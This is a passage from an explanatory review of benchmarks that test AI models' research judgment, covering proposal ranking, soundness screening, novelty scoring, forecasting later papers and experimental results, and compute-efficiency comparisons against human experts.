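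This reasoning relies on assumptions that hold only approximately. The raters weren't equally accurate, since the labels came from researchers who were strongly confident, while the scores used to check them came from researchers with any level of confidence. If the researchers doing the checking were right 80% of the time, the labels would have to be right 95% of the time to produce 77% agreement, and the ceiling would be 95%. The raters' errors probably weren't independent either. All ten raters came from two organisations in the same field and may share its fashions, which would raise their agreement without making them more accurate and lower the score of a judge who saw past those fashions.

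The 87% ceiling also applies only to general judgment. A model that learned the quirks of the researcher who supplied 38 of the labels could in principle score higher, because it would reproduce that researcher's mistakes too.

With only 92 pairs, the standard error of a score is about 5 percentage points. The 95% interval around Fable 5's 60% therefore runs from about 50% to 70%, and the implied q could be anywhere from 50% to 77%. The human estimate is uncertain by about 9 points in either direction. These intervals are too narrow, because the pairs share proposals and so aren't independent.

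Four proposals appear ten times each. Without them, human agreement on the remaining 52 pairs falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, so the gap shrinks from 17 points to 8. However, Baig and colleagues get 83% human agreement when they use only the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. People are probably better than Fable 5 at this task, but these data don't show by how much.

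### How the models did

The team tested 19 models, each at the highest reasoning effort tested. For each pair of proposals, a model gave the probability that a particular researcher had scored the first one higher. The team averaged each model's answers over both orders of the proposals and over versions with and without the original question.

Behind Fable 5 came Moonshot's Kimi K3 with 59% and xAI's Grok 4.5 with 58%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 48% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%. The average was 52%. Only Fable 5 did better than the range one would expect from guessing, and only narrowly. The best of 19 independent coin-tossers would be expected to get almost 60% on a test of this length. (Models share many of their errors, so the best of 19 guessing models would probably do a little worse than that.)

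Fable 5 did better when it thought for longer, which is stronger evidence that it has some real ability. Its score rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. In a harder version of the test, where it rated one proposal at a time without seeing the other, its score rose from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both versions.

The scores are too noisy to rank the models. Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored 56% and beat Opus 5, but its score fell to 40% without the four most common proposals.

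Low scores might also mean that the test failed to bring out judgment the models had. The team tried giving them the rubric that the human raters had used, or examples of researchers' scores and comments on other questions, or both:

| Model | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
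| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |

The rubric helped all five models at least slightly, and the main results include it. Examples helped Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol but made Opus 5 worse. The team read the models' explanations and found that the models often drew crude rules from the examples. In one case, a model leaned slightly against a proposal partly because the proposal relied on synthetic data, which the researcher seemed to mark down elsewhere. A rule like that could raise a model's benchmark score without making it better at judging research.

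The wording of the task also affected the scores. When the team asked the models for their own opinions instead of a prediction about a researcher, Opus 5's score rose from 51%, which looked like guessing, to 62%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's hardly changed. Opus 5's gain was as large as the gap between the top and the middle of the original ranking.

### What misled the models

A judge's opinion shouldn't depend on which proposal comes first. Swapping the order changed the probabilities from Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max by 25 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for Fable 5. Part of Qwen3.7-Max's change is inconsistency unrelated to order, since its probabilities also moved by 16 points when the team repeated a request in the same order. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to score lower, even though the scores average over both orders.

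The models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question. Under the rubric, raters should judge the quality of the research instead. In the invented example, a model with this bias would choose proposal A because it offers exactly the requested chart of behaviour against length, even though B might be the more valuable project.

The bias shows up in the 18 pairs whose proposals answer the same question. A classifier labeled 42% of the models' explanations for these pairs as relying mainly on fit to the question, compared with 5% for pairs from different questions. Fable 5 scored 31% on the 18 pairs with the question visible, which is worse than guessing, and 47% with it hidden. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 points. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 with the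 questions visible.

A further test suggests that the models' ratings captured some of what the experts valued, but that their overall choices didn't reflect it. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable or more novel. The models' overall preferences closely followed their own ratings of importance (correlations of 0.56 to 0.83), but the experts' preferences barely followed those ratings (0.07 to 0.23). The experts' preferences were more closely related to the models' ratings of novelty (0.36 to 0.51), which had almost no positive influence on the models' own choices. Changing how these models weigh a proposal's qualities may therefore matter more than improving how well they recognize them.

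### Ten minutes per proposal

Some readers of the benchmark have objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent 90 minutes scoring 15 proposals for five questions and another 60 minutes discussing them. That averages ten minutes per proposal, for projects that would occupy two people for four months. In the main test, the models used at most a few thousand words of reasoning and worked from the text they were given.

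The objection seems right, and an informal trial by the team supports it. In December 2025 the team entered two model-written proposals, its favourites out of 40, in a real selection round for the fellowship. The selectors didn't notice that a model had written them. One came last and the other 37th out of 74. The team concluded that good model-written proposals can look comparable to human ones when a researcher has up to 30 minutes to review them, and that this is partly a limitation of quick reviews. With more time, the experts might agree with one another more often and might change their minds about which proposals are good, but nobody knows whether the models would then look better or worse.

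Another complaint is that the researchers could talk to each other while each model worked alone. The developers replied that a good reasoning model should use extra thinking time more efficiently on its own than when a script makes it imitate a discussion. They accepted that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. This claim is narrower than saying that models have worse taste than researchers, because a researcher working alone was barely more consistent than chance.

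### Better designs, disputed questions

The overall score in TASTE combines the choice of problem with the design of the study. SnyderBench, a benchmark in political science, separates them. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) describe how they asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics for this benchmark. Each model tried 15 times, which produced more than 260 usable proposals. As examples of good taste, the models received summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist and Hall's former adviser.

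Graders then compared a model's proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. Some graders were PhD candidates in American politics, chosen because they didn't know Snyder's work well, and others were AI models. For each pair, they judged which design would more convincingly answer its own research question, and which study would teach people more about something important in American politics, assuming nobody knew the answers yet.

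Early models did badly on design. Graders preferred GPT-4's design to Snyder's only 9% of the time. These early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which can't separate the policy's effect from whatever led those states to adopt it. From January 2026, almost all new models beat Snyder's papers on design. They had learned to look for natural experiments, in which an accident of history or law causes otherwise similar people or places to be treated differently.

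This is good evidence that the models' experimental taste has improved quickly, at least in one style of political science. It is weaker evidence that the models design better studies than Snyder would today, because many of the papers are decades old and the models could draw on what the field has since learned about research design.

The newest models still mostly lost to Snyder's papers on the importance of the question. The comparison was harder on the models in one respect, because Snyder's papers were highly cited ones from a long career, while the models' proposals were an unselected set from 15 attempts. A model that submitted only its best question might do much better.

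The human graders also did not consistently agree about which questions were better. Hall and Myers therefore doubt that the quality of a research question in their field is a meaningful target for a model. The disagreement may also undermine the claim that people choose better questions.

It does so only in part. If the graders had chosen at random, models and Snyder would each have won about half the time, but the models won less often than that. Graders can favour one source overall without agreeing about individual pairs. If every grader had a 70% chance of choosing Snyder's question in any pair, two graders would agree on 58% of pairs (0.7² + 0.3²). That is exactly the agreement expected by chance from graders with that preference, so a measure that corrects for chance would be zero, even though Snyder would clearly win over hundreds of comparisons.

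A result like that would show that graders tend to prefer Snyder's questions, but not why they prefer them or whether they can tell a good question from a bad one. Hall and Myers suggest that a good question may be what the economist Alex Imas calls a relational good, which people value because a person made it. But the graders didn't know who had written what, so this could have influenced them only if they guessed who wrote each question. They may instead have recognised the kind of question their field rewards.

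The lack of agreement doesn't prove that there is nothing to agree about, either. The researchers in TASTE also agreed at a rate close to chance when they worked alone, but after discussion and filtering, much of what remained was consistent. Political scientists might converge in the same way on which questions are clearly good or clearly trivial. Until someone tests this, the claim that people choose better questions rests mostly on a preference that the graders couldn't apply consistently.

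### Rejecting flawed plans

Choosing the better of two proposals is different from rejecting a bad one, because both proposals in a pair may be bad. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise a flawed research plan before anyone carries it out. They started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, between 2022 and 2026. They kept papers whose reviewers broadly agreed about soundness, meaning roughly whether the methods could support the conclusions. A model then extracted the hypothesis and planned experiments from each paper, leaving out the results. The benchmark has 641 plans with high soundness scores and 458 with low ones.

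With an ordinary prompt, 12 models approved on average 92% of the sound plans but also 74% of the unsound ones. When the prompt told them to reject any plan that wasn't clearly strong, they approved 36% of the sound plans and 20% of the unsound ones.

Suppose a laboratory has 50 sound plans and 50 unsound ones. With the ordinary prompt, an average model would approve 46 of the sound plans and 37 of the unsound ones, so it would filter out very little. With the strict prompt, it would approve 18 sound plans and 10 unsound ones. The laboratory would waste less money on bad experiments, but it would also lose almost two-thirds of its good ones. The gap between the two approval rates was about 18 points with the ordinary prompt and 16 with the strict one, so the strict prompt made the models reject more plans without making them better at telling sound plans from unsound ones.

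Some models did better than these averages. GPT-5.4 with the ordinary prompt approved 75% of sound plans and 35% of unsound ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well with the strict prompt. But GPT-5.4 with the strict prompt rejected every plan, so a prompt that works well with one model can be useless with another.

Reviewers had seen the complete papers, and poor results may have lowered their opinion of the methods. To check this, Ho and colleagues had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the plans without seeing the results. The models still approved 65% of the plans that these experts considered unsound. Only one expert judged each plan, however, so we can't compare the models with how well a second expert would have done.

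Models can detect serious flaws. The researchers took 100 sound plans and changed them so that the experiments no longer tested the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of the originals but 1% of the altered versions. Models have difficulty with subtler flaws, which are also the ones people most need help finding.

Models also have trouble judging novelty. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) introduced RINoBench, a benchmark of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. Each idea has a novelty score from 1 to 5 based on reviewers' opinions. Seven models, none newer than GPT-5, read each idea with summaries of related papers and predicted its score. They mostly answered 3 or 4, and none correctly identified an idea that reviewers considered not novel at all.

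The best of them, GPT-5, was off by 0.93 points on average. Given how the scores in the test set are distributed, a program that always answered 3 would have been off by only 0.86. Yet GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new, and they contained very few invented claims. These models are old, and *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (Wiggers, 2026) introduces a newer benchmark of novelty judgments from the research institute Ai2.

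This gap between explanations and verdicts may help to reconcile these results with a much more favourable one. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI-written reviews of journal articles with human reviews that editors and authors had judged unusually good, written by well-paid experts. The AI reviews were better by every measure King and Worthington could construct. But a review can be thorough and accurate without making clear which of its objections is fatal, and the AI reviews that Kirgis and colleagues' agents received had this weakness. Reviewers of a finished article also have its results to work with, which the models in SoundnessBench did not.

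## Testing models against later publications and results

Reviewers of a proposal have to guess how it would turn out, which is one reason they disagree. In another kind of test, the tester gives a model only what researchers knew by a chosen date and asks it to judge or propose research. The tester then compares the model's answers with the papers that the field went on to publish and cite, or with later experimental results.

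The cutoff date can be in the past, so researchers don't have to wait years to score the model, but its training data may then already include the results.

### Keeping the future out of the model

Leakage occurs when a model's training data contains information from after the chosen date. A model trained on text up to March 2026 can't be fairly tested on forecasting the papers of January 2026. Its training data may include those papers, or just later text showing that a certain method was widely discussed by March.

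*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that even a faint trace of leaked information matters. Suppose a model without leaked information would give an event a 60% chance, and the event happens. The squared error is 0.4², or 0.16. If leaked hints move the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, the error falls to 0.04, a reduction of three-quarters. In general, moving the forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth removes a fraction w(2 − w) of the squared error.

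Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a given date doesn't work. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical studies, cites evidence that models still use later knowledge when it bears on the answer. The usual check for leakage, which is whether a model scores better on events from before its training cutoff than on events from after it, doesn't work either. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still scored enough higher on the older questions to look contaminated. Models know more about the months close to their cutoff, which produces the same pattern in the scores as leakage.

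Two precautions are more reliable. The first is to use only events from after every tested model's cutoff. *BioStudyBench* takes every task from a paper that first appeared after June 2026, and it dropped 95 candidates because earlier preprints existed. Such a test becomes unreliable when the next models come out, since they may have been trained on the answers. The second is to include a model too old to know the answers and check whether the newer models have an advantage that their general ability doesn't explain.

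### What a field publishes next

AI safety researchers ran an early test of whether models could predict which papers would gather citations fastest. They took 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, fitted a line to each paper's citation count over its first 15 months, and ranked the papers by slope. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 then compared the papers' core ideas in pairs, and the researchers used these comparisons to produce each model's ranking. All three models were about equally bad at predicting the citation ranking, however the researchers worded the request, and longer technical summaries hardly helped. The models came out long after the papers did, so any leaked information about the papers' reception should have raised their scores. However, citations depend on much besides quality, and the test covered a small set of papers on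 one topic.

Comparing a model's own ideas with later papers is harder, because a vague idea matches almost anything. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models the recent literature on a machine-learning topic and collected up to five predicted ideas, which another model checked against papers from roughly the next four months. They ran this test 624 times across 52 topics. Working from a one-paragraph summary of the literature, the small model Qwen2.5-7B got at least one idea right 95% of the time, compared with 76% for the more capable GPT-4.1.

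Qwen's ideas were also much broader. A model rated a sample of the ideas for breadth without seeing the outcomes. The broadest group had matched a later paper 41% of the time, and the narrowest group 21%. Li and colleagues don't attribute the whole gap between the two models to breadth, but a prediction as broad as "better methods for medical imaging" is easy to match to a later paper. People find this kind of matching difficult too. Eight annotators who judged matches in an earlier version of the experiment agreed only slightly more often than chance.

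In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) reduced the problem by comparing ideas part by part. They cut off the literature at the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. Agents running six models searched this literature and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The team compared the proposals with the papers that researchers in the same areas published from January to August 2026, about 1,100 in the smallest area and 5,200 in the largest.

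The first score compares the works that proposals and papers cite. If a paper and a proposal each cite ten works and have four in common, they share 4 of 16 distinct works, an overlap of 0.25. The score uses two averages, the overlap between each proposal and its closest paper and the overlap between each paper and its closest proposal, and it is high only if both are high. A thousand proposals that all resemble one paper therefore score badly.

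The second score compares ideas. One model summarises every document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model decides whether two documents agree under each heading. Rarer agreements get more weight. In machine learning systems, about 28% of the 2026 papers address the same problem as a similar 2026 paper, but only 4% use the same approach. The weight is −log₂ of this fraction, which gives 1.8 for the problem and 4.6 for the approach, so matching the approach counts about two and a half times as much as matching the problem.

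Human papers don't overlap much with one another either. By the same weighted measure, the other papers of 2026 cover only 11–14% of what a typical paper contains. The models' proposals reached 18% of this human level on ideas and 26% of the corresponding level on citations.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the literature available to the agents ended in December. A paper from August 2026 can respond to a system released in February, and so can a hundred others, which will then resemble one another. People also outnumbered the agents, which usually wrote 300 proposals per condition, but this seems to matter less, because groups up to 17 times larger still fell well short.

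Leakage doesn't seem to have raised the scores. Four of the six models may have seen some of the 2026 papers in training. The other two, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5, couldn't have, and they matched more ideas than the newer four (26% of the human level, compared with 14%).

### Shared directions, different approaches

The models often found the directions that people pursued. In automated research, Zhong and colleagues assigned topics to agents running DeepSeek-V4-Flash and let them read one another's proposals. The agents covered nearly all of the community's tasks and methods, weighted by how common they were, and about half of its task-method combinations. But they matched barely more ideas than agents without assigned topics or access to others' proposals.

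For each part of an idea, the next table gives the share of 2026 papers on automated research that had a match, either among the other papers or among proposals by agents with an assigned topic.

| Part of the idea | Other 2026 papers | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 19.1% | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| Motivation | 38.3% | 14.1% | 4.8% |
| Approach | 4.5% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Research plan | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

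Zhong and colleagues conclude that models' main weakness is turning a recognised problem into a concrete approach, which fits the results for DeepSeek better than those for Llama 4 Scout. People also agree on approaches less often than on problems, because an approach is more specific. Relative to the human figures, DeepSeek drops from 18% on problems to 10% on approaches and 3% on plans, while Llama does slightly better on approaches (35%) than on problems (28%) and does worse only on plans.

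A proposal that differs from the paper's approach may also be good. Some language models contain many smaller networks called experts and use only a few of them for each word, but fetching an expert from slow memory takes time. To reduce this delay, one 2026 paper trained the model to choose recently used experts more often. Qwen3.8-27B proposed the same method in one run. In another, it proposed predicting which experts the language model would need and fetching them early. The second proposal counts as a miss on approach, but the comparison doesn't show that it would work less well.

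### A narrower range of ideas

A collection of proposals can be lopsided even if no single proposal is wrong. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan took 11,683 papers from machine-learning conferences and *Nature Communications* and identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired each one. For each paper, nine models were given the titles and abstracts of these earlier works, and each proposed a new idea. Another model then assigned every idea to one of seven kinds of gap that motivated it, such as a contradiction or a missing explanation. It also assigned each idea to one of seven kinds of contribution, such as a formal derivation or a new tool.

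Models proposed connecting existing work much more often than people did. A disconnect between separate lines of work motivated 12% of human ideas, compared with 47–64% of the ideas from each model. Synthesis was the main contribution in 5% of human ideas and 23–39% of model ideas. Gemini 3.1 Pro's motivations were closest to the human distribution, but more than a third of its ideas would still have to move to another category to match it. In a closer comparison with two of the models, people proposed replacing a component about ten times as often (9.1% against 0.9%).

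The task itself encourages connecting things, because anyone given half a dozen abstracts and asked to find a gap will probably think of combining them. The human authors may instead have started from a failed experiment or years of annoyance with a method. Rewording the prompt didn't remove the bias, but the models still had only the papers to start from. Giving two of the models summaries of the full papers moved their ideas further from the human distribution.

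Letting Qwen3-8B reason at length also raised the share of its ideas that set out to connect separate work, from 50% to 71%. Bao, Evans and colleagues found that reasoning models explored a wider range of hypotheses than other models. The two findings may be compatible, though they seem to conflict, because Bao and colleagues measured how similar the ideas were in meaning, and ideas about very different subjects can all be proposals to connect two literatures. They also found that all 26 models they tested were less likely than people to propose that one thing has no effect on another.

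### Whether agreeing with the field is taste

A researcher with excellent taste could do badly on all these comparisons. If a field spends 2026 on a fashionable dead end, a model that follows the field will outscore a researcher who foresaw the dead end. Most papers that appear within four months of a cutoff were probably under way before it, so a researcher who acted on a correct forecast from Li and colleagues' test would usually be too late. Knowing what others are about to do is still useful, partly because it shows a researcher what to avoid.

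Zhong and colleagues tested whether the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities. Eleven reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which was which. On a 0-to-100 scale, the proposals scored about 11 points lower than the papers overall, whether or not they had a match. On expected success, however, matched proposals scored 15 points lower than the papers and unmatched ones 26 points lower. Zhong and colleagues take this as evidence that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions.

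That may be true on average, but the reviewers were predicting success rather than observing it. They also correctly labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, which may have influenced their ratings. And the papers described ideas that researchers had already carried out and found worth writing up, whereas nobody had filtered the proposals for promise.

The reviewers' ratings also suggest that matching human ideas is a poor measure of quality. Of the six models, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest overall rating, 23 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the worst at matching but got 47, close to the human papers' 49. These averages are rough because there were only about 16 proposals per model.

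One improvement is to give ideas more credit when the papers they match became influential. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) scored ideas by the citations and conference acceptances of matching papers from the next 30 months. A system that looked up relevant literature scored 2.5 times as high as one that didn't, though the two systems' ratings from a model judge did not differ significantly. Ideas the judge rated as more novel tended to score lower against later papers (correlation −0.29). Jiang concludes that models overvalue ideas that sound novel but never materialise. That is plausible, but an unusual idea is also less likely to have a match, even if it is good.

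### Predicting which method will work

Experiments can show whether an idea works even if the rest of the field ignored it. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) describe two methods for the same task, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and ask a model to predict which did better on several benchmarks. Both results come from the same paper, which makes them more comparable.

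The team trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 of these pairs and tested it on 1,585 others. To limit leakage, every test pair included at least one method that appeared after the model's June 2024 cutoff, and the system could look up only papers from before then. The descriptions left out results, and students checked them against the original papers. The team also recruited 25 experts to make predictions for 45 pairs about language processing. Five experts judged each pair, and they spent about nine minutes on each prediction.

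| Who predicted | 45 language-processing pairs | All 1,585 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 48.9% | – |
| Best expert on each topic | 60.0% | – |
| GPT-4.1 with literature search, untrained | – | 51.9% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with literature search | 64.4% | 77.0% |

The experts did no better than chance, and the best expert on each topic looks good partly because the team chose that person after seeing the scores. But the trained system got only seven more pairs right than the majority vote, 29 to 22, and the 95% interval around its 64.4% accuracy runs from about 50% to 78%.

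Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, which may understate their ability. They asked each question twice, with the methods in both orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would score only 25%. A model that contradicted itself on a third of the pairs and got 78% of the rest right would score 52%, the same as GPT-4.1. Some of the gain from training may therefore come from greater consistency.

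The team also checked whether the trained system relied on shortcuts. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing methods did not lead the system to favor them, and it had only a slight bias towards longer descriptions. The test with the least risk of leaked results used 33 comparisons between a new idea and an existing method, from projects that had never been online. The system got 21 of the 33 right (63.6%). This is encouraging but weak evidence, since always picking whichever side won more often would also beat 50%.

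A follow-up reached a similar score with a much smaller model. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. After training, a model with 8 billion parameters got 77% right, compared with 61% for GPT-5. Their main test uses different ideas from those in training but doesn't split them by date, so the model's pretraining data could have included the winners. They report that the skill carried over to results from 2024 onwards in other fields, but the model they trained came out in 2025, so its pretraining data may have included some of those results too.

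Predicting results in the natural sciences is harder. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, asked about 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology from papers published after March 2025. Models were right 14–26% of the time and human experts about 20%. (Many questions required a number or a written answer, so guessing would score far below 50%.)

The experts' one clear advantage was knowing when they could trust their predictions. Their accuracy was about 5% on outcomes they considered least predictable without an experiment and about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed around 20% regardless of how predictable they considered the outcome. Knowing which outcomes are predictable may matter more than average accuracy when choosing experiments, because there is little point in running one whose result is already clear. The models in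 this test are about a year old, and newer ones may be better calibrated.

### Carrying out the ideas

Predictions about published methods cover only ideas that somebody chose to test. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) instead paid 43 researchers to each carry out one randomly assigned idea. An agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 24 of the ideas, and human experts produced the other 19. The researchers spent 103 hours on average, could change experimental details but not the central method, and wrote up their results as short papers. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from scored the papers from 1 to 10, and the team compared these scores with other reviewers' scores for the original proposals.

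| Score | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The first set of reviewers rated the model ideas higher than the human ideas, and the second set rated them lower. The final difference isn't statistically significant when each idea counts once, so the study doesn't show that the human ideas were better. But the model ideas' ratings fell significantly more than the human ideas' ratings. Generally harsher reviewers in the second set can't explain this, since they reviewed both kinds of idea.

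The first reviewers often assumed that a method would work. The second group could see that it hadn't, and also noticed missing comparisons and how much computing the methods needed. A little of the drop came from changes made for feasibility. Six of the model ideas called for studies with human evaluators, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money, but leaving these ideas out doesn't change the conclusion.

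Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and all the ideas were about prompting language models. A longer-lasting finding may be that reviewers' scores before the experiments were mostly weak predictors of scores afterwards. The more exciting a model idea had seemed, the lower it tended to score on excitement later. Benchmarks such as TASTE take their labels from experts who read proposals, so a model could match those labels well and still choose ideas that fail.

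Forty-three projects took more than 4,000 hours, so later studies have had models carry out the ideas. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns written ideas into code and runs hundreds of them in parallel. They applied it to two problems, with models proposing new ideas over ten rounds after seeing earlier results. The best idea for teaching a small model mathematics raised its accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course. The best idea for training a small language model quickly cut the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was 2.1 minutes.

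Si and colleagues also used the results as rewards to train a model that proposes ideas. Its ideas improved on average, but its best idea didn't, because the model converged on a few simple changes that were easy to implement. So rewarding real results can also narrow a model's ideas.

Results also depend on which model implements the ideas. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented its own ideas for the mathematics problem, 84% ran successfully, compared with 42% when GPT-5 implemented the same ideas. A failed experiment may therefore reflect a poor implementation of a good idea.

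### Why experimental results are the stronger test

Experimental results are a stronger test of judgment than later publications. They can support an idea that nobody else would have tried, which a comparison with the literature scores as a miss, and they can count against an idea that everyone liked. They also protect better against leakage, because a tester can run a new experiment whose result can't have been in the model's training data.

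The drawback of testing against results is that someone has to decide beforehand which results count as good. Wen and colleagues' system predicts which method will win on a benchmark, but the benchmark itself may not be worth caring about. These tests therefore mostly measure experimental taste and, to some extent, screening. Later publications can be used to test problem selection and are easier to collect at scale, but a high score may only mean that the model can predict where its field is heading.

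Combining the two would be more informative. Researchers could carry out a random sample of the proposals from Zhong and colleagues' study that no 2026 paper matched, along with some that had a match. Reviewers gave the unmatched proposals an average of 47 out of 100 for expected success. If many of the unmatched proposals worked, the low matching scores would be partly due to good ideas that the field had missed.

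## Testing models by how many experiments they need

A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. Suppose two people are trying to make the same language model more accurate, and each experiment occupies a chip for two hours. One reaches the target accuracy after five experiments, or ten hours of chip time. The other takes ten experiments, or twenty hours, because half of them test ideas that an expert would have skipped. An evaluator can therefore measure experimental taste in hours of machine time, without asking anyone to rate the ideas.

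Counting the experiments a model needs also tests more of the skill than asking it to predict which of two finished methods performed better. A researcher has to choose each experiment in light of the last one, decide when to give up on a line of work and recognise when an apparent improvement is only noise.

### A researcher who can't write code

In TasteVal, the benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn, the tested model plays a Researcher that describes experiments in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports the numbers without interpreting them. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a model can't gain an advantage by programming better. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder returns it without running the experiment, because filling the gap would mean making a research decision. Nobody tells the Coder whether a person or a model wrote the description.

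The Researcher has one H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, and can run one experiment at a time. A run ends after 40 hours of chip use or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Thinking doesn't count towards the 40 hours. After each experiment the Researcher sees a score on a validation set, but the final score comes from a test set that it never sees.

The eight tasks are secret, but an example that Jaffe and Sherburn wrote and didn't use gives an idea of them. The Researcher has to pick 500 million tokens (fragments of words) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A small language model then trains on the selection, and the score is the model's average prediction error, with every language counting equally. The pool has 1.2 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu, so the Researcher has to decide whether to repeat the Zulu pages.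 It also has to decide whether to filter out menus and spam first. In the sample exchange, the Researcher starts by giving each language an equal share with no filtering, which provides a reference point for everything it tries later.

Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked on the tasks with the same Coder and budgets. Before starting, they were paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task is the baseline.

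### Calculating the compute multiplier

If the expert needs 20 H100-hours to reach a certain score and the model needs 8.7, the model's compute multiplier is 20/8.7, or 2.3.

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the weaker run's final score. The weaker run counts as taking its full 40 hours, and the stronger run counts as taking only the hours it needed to reach that score. A model that matches the expert's final score after 17.4 hours gets 40/17.4, again 2.3. If the expert instead reaches the model's final score after 4 hours, the model gets 4/40, or 0.1.

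Each model made six attempts at each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn combined the results with a geometric mean. A model with a multiplier of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another correctly gets an overall multiplier of 1, while an ordinary average would give 2.1.

The method works badly for models far from the expert's level, because very weak models all tie and very strong ones get no credit for what they do after overtaking the expert. Jaffe and Sherburn compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Opus 5.0, and convert the results into expert units, so the figure for Opus 5.5 is partly a comparison with another model. But comparing every model directly with the experts hardly changes the recent trend.

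| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31–1.09 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
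| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

Final performance doesn't depend on how long a run took. It is scaled so that a deliberately naive solution scores 0 and the expert's final solution scores 1. Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose compute multiplier is clearly above 1. An average run with it cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, most of it salary.

### Doubling every three months, or every fifteen

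The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Since then it has doubled about every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final performance has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant change in pace.

Both can be true because progress slows down as a run goes on. Suppose an expert's score rises by 0.1 each time the hours double, from 0.8 after 10 hours to 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A model that is always 0.1 ahead reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and 1.1 after 40. Its compute multiplier is 2, but its final score is only 10% higher than the expert's. On this curve, Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 would correspond to a final score of 1.12, close to the 1.14 it achieved.

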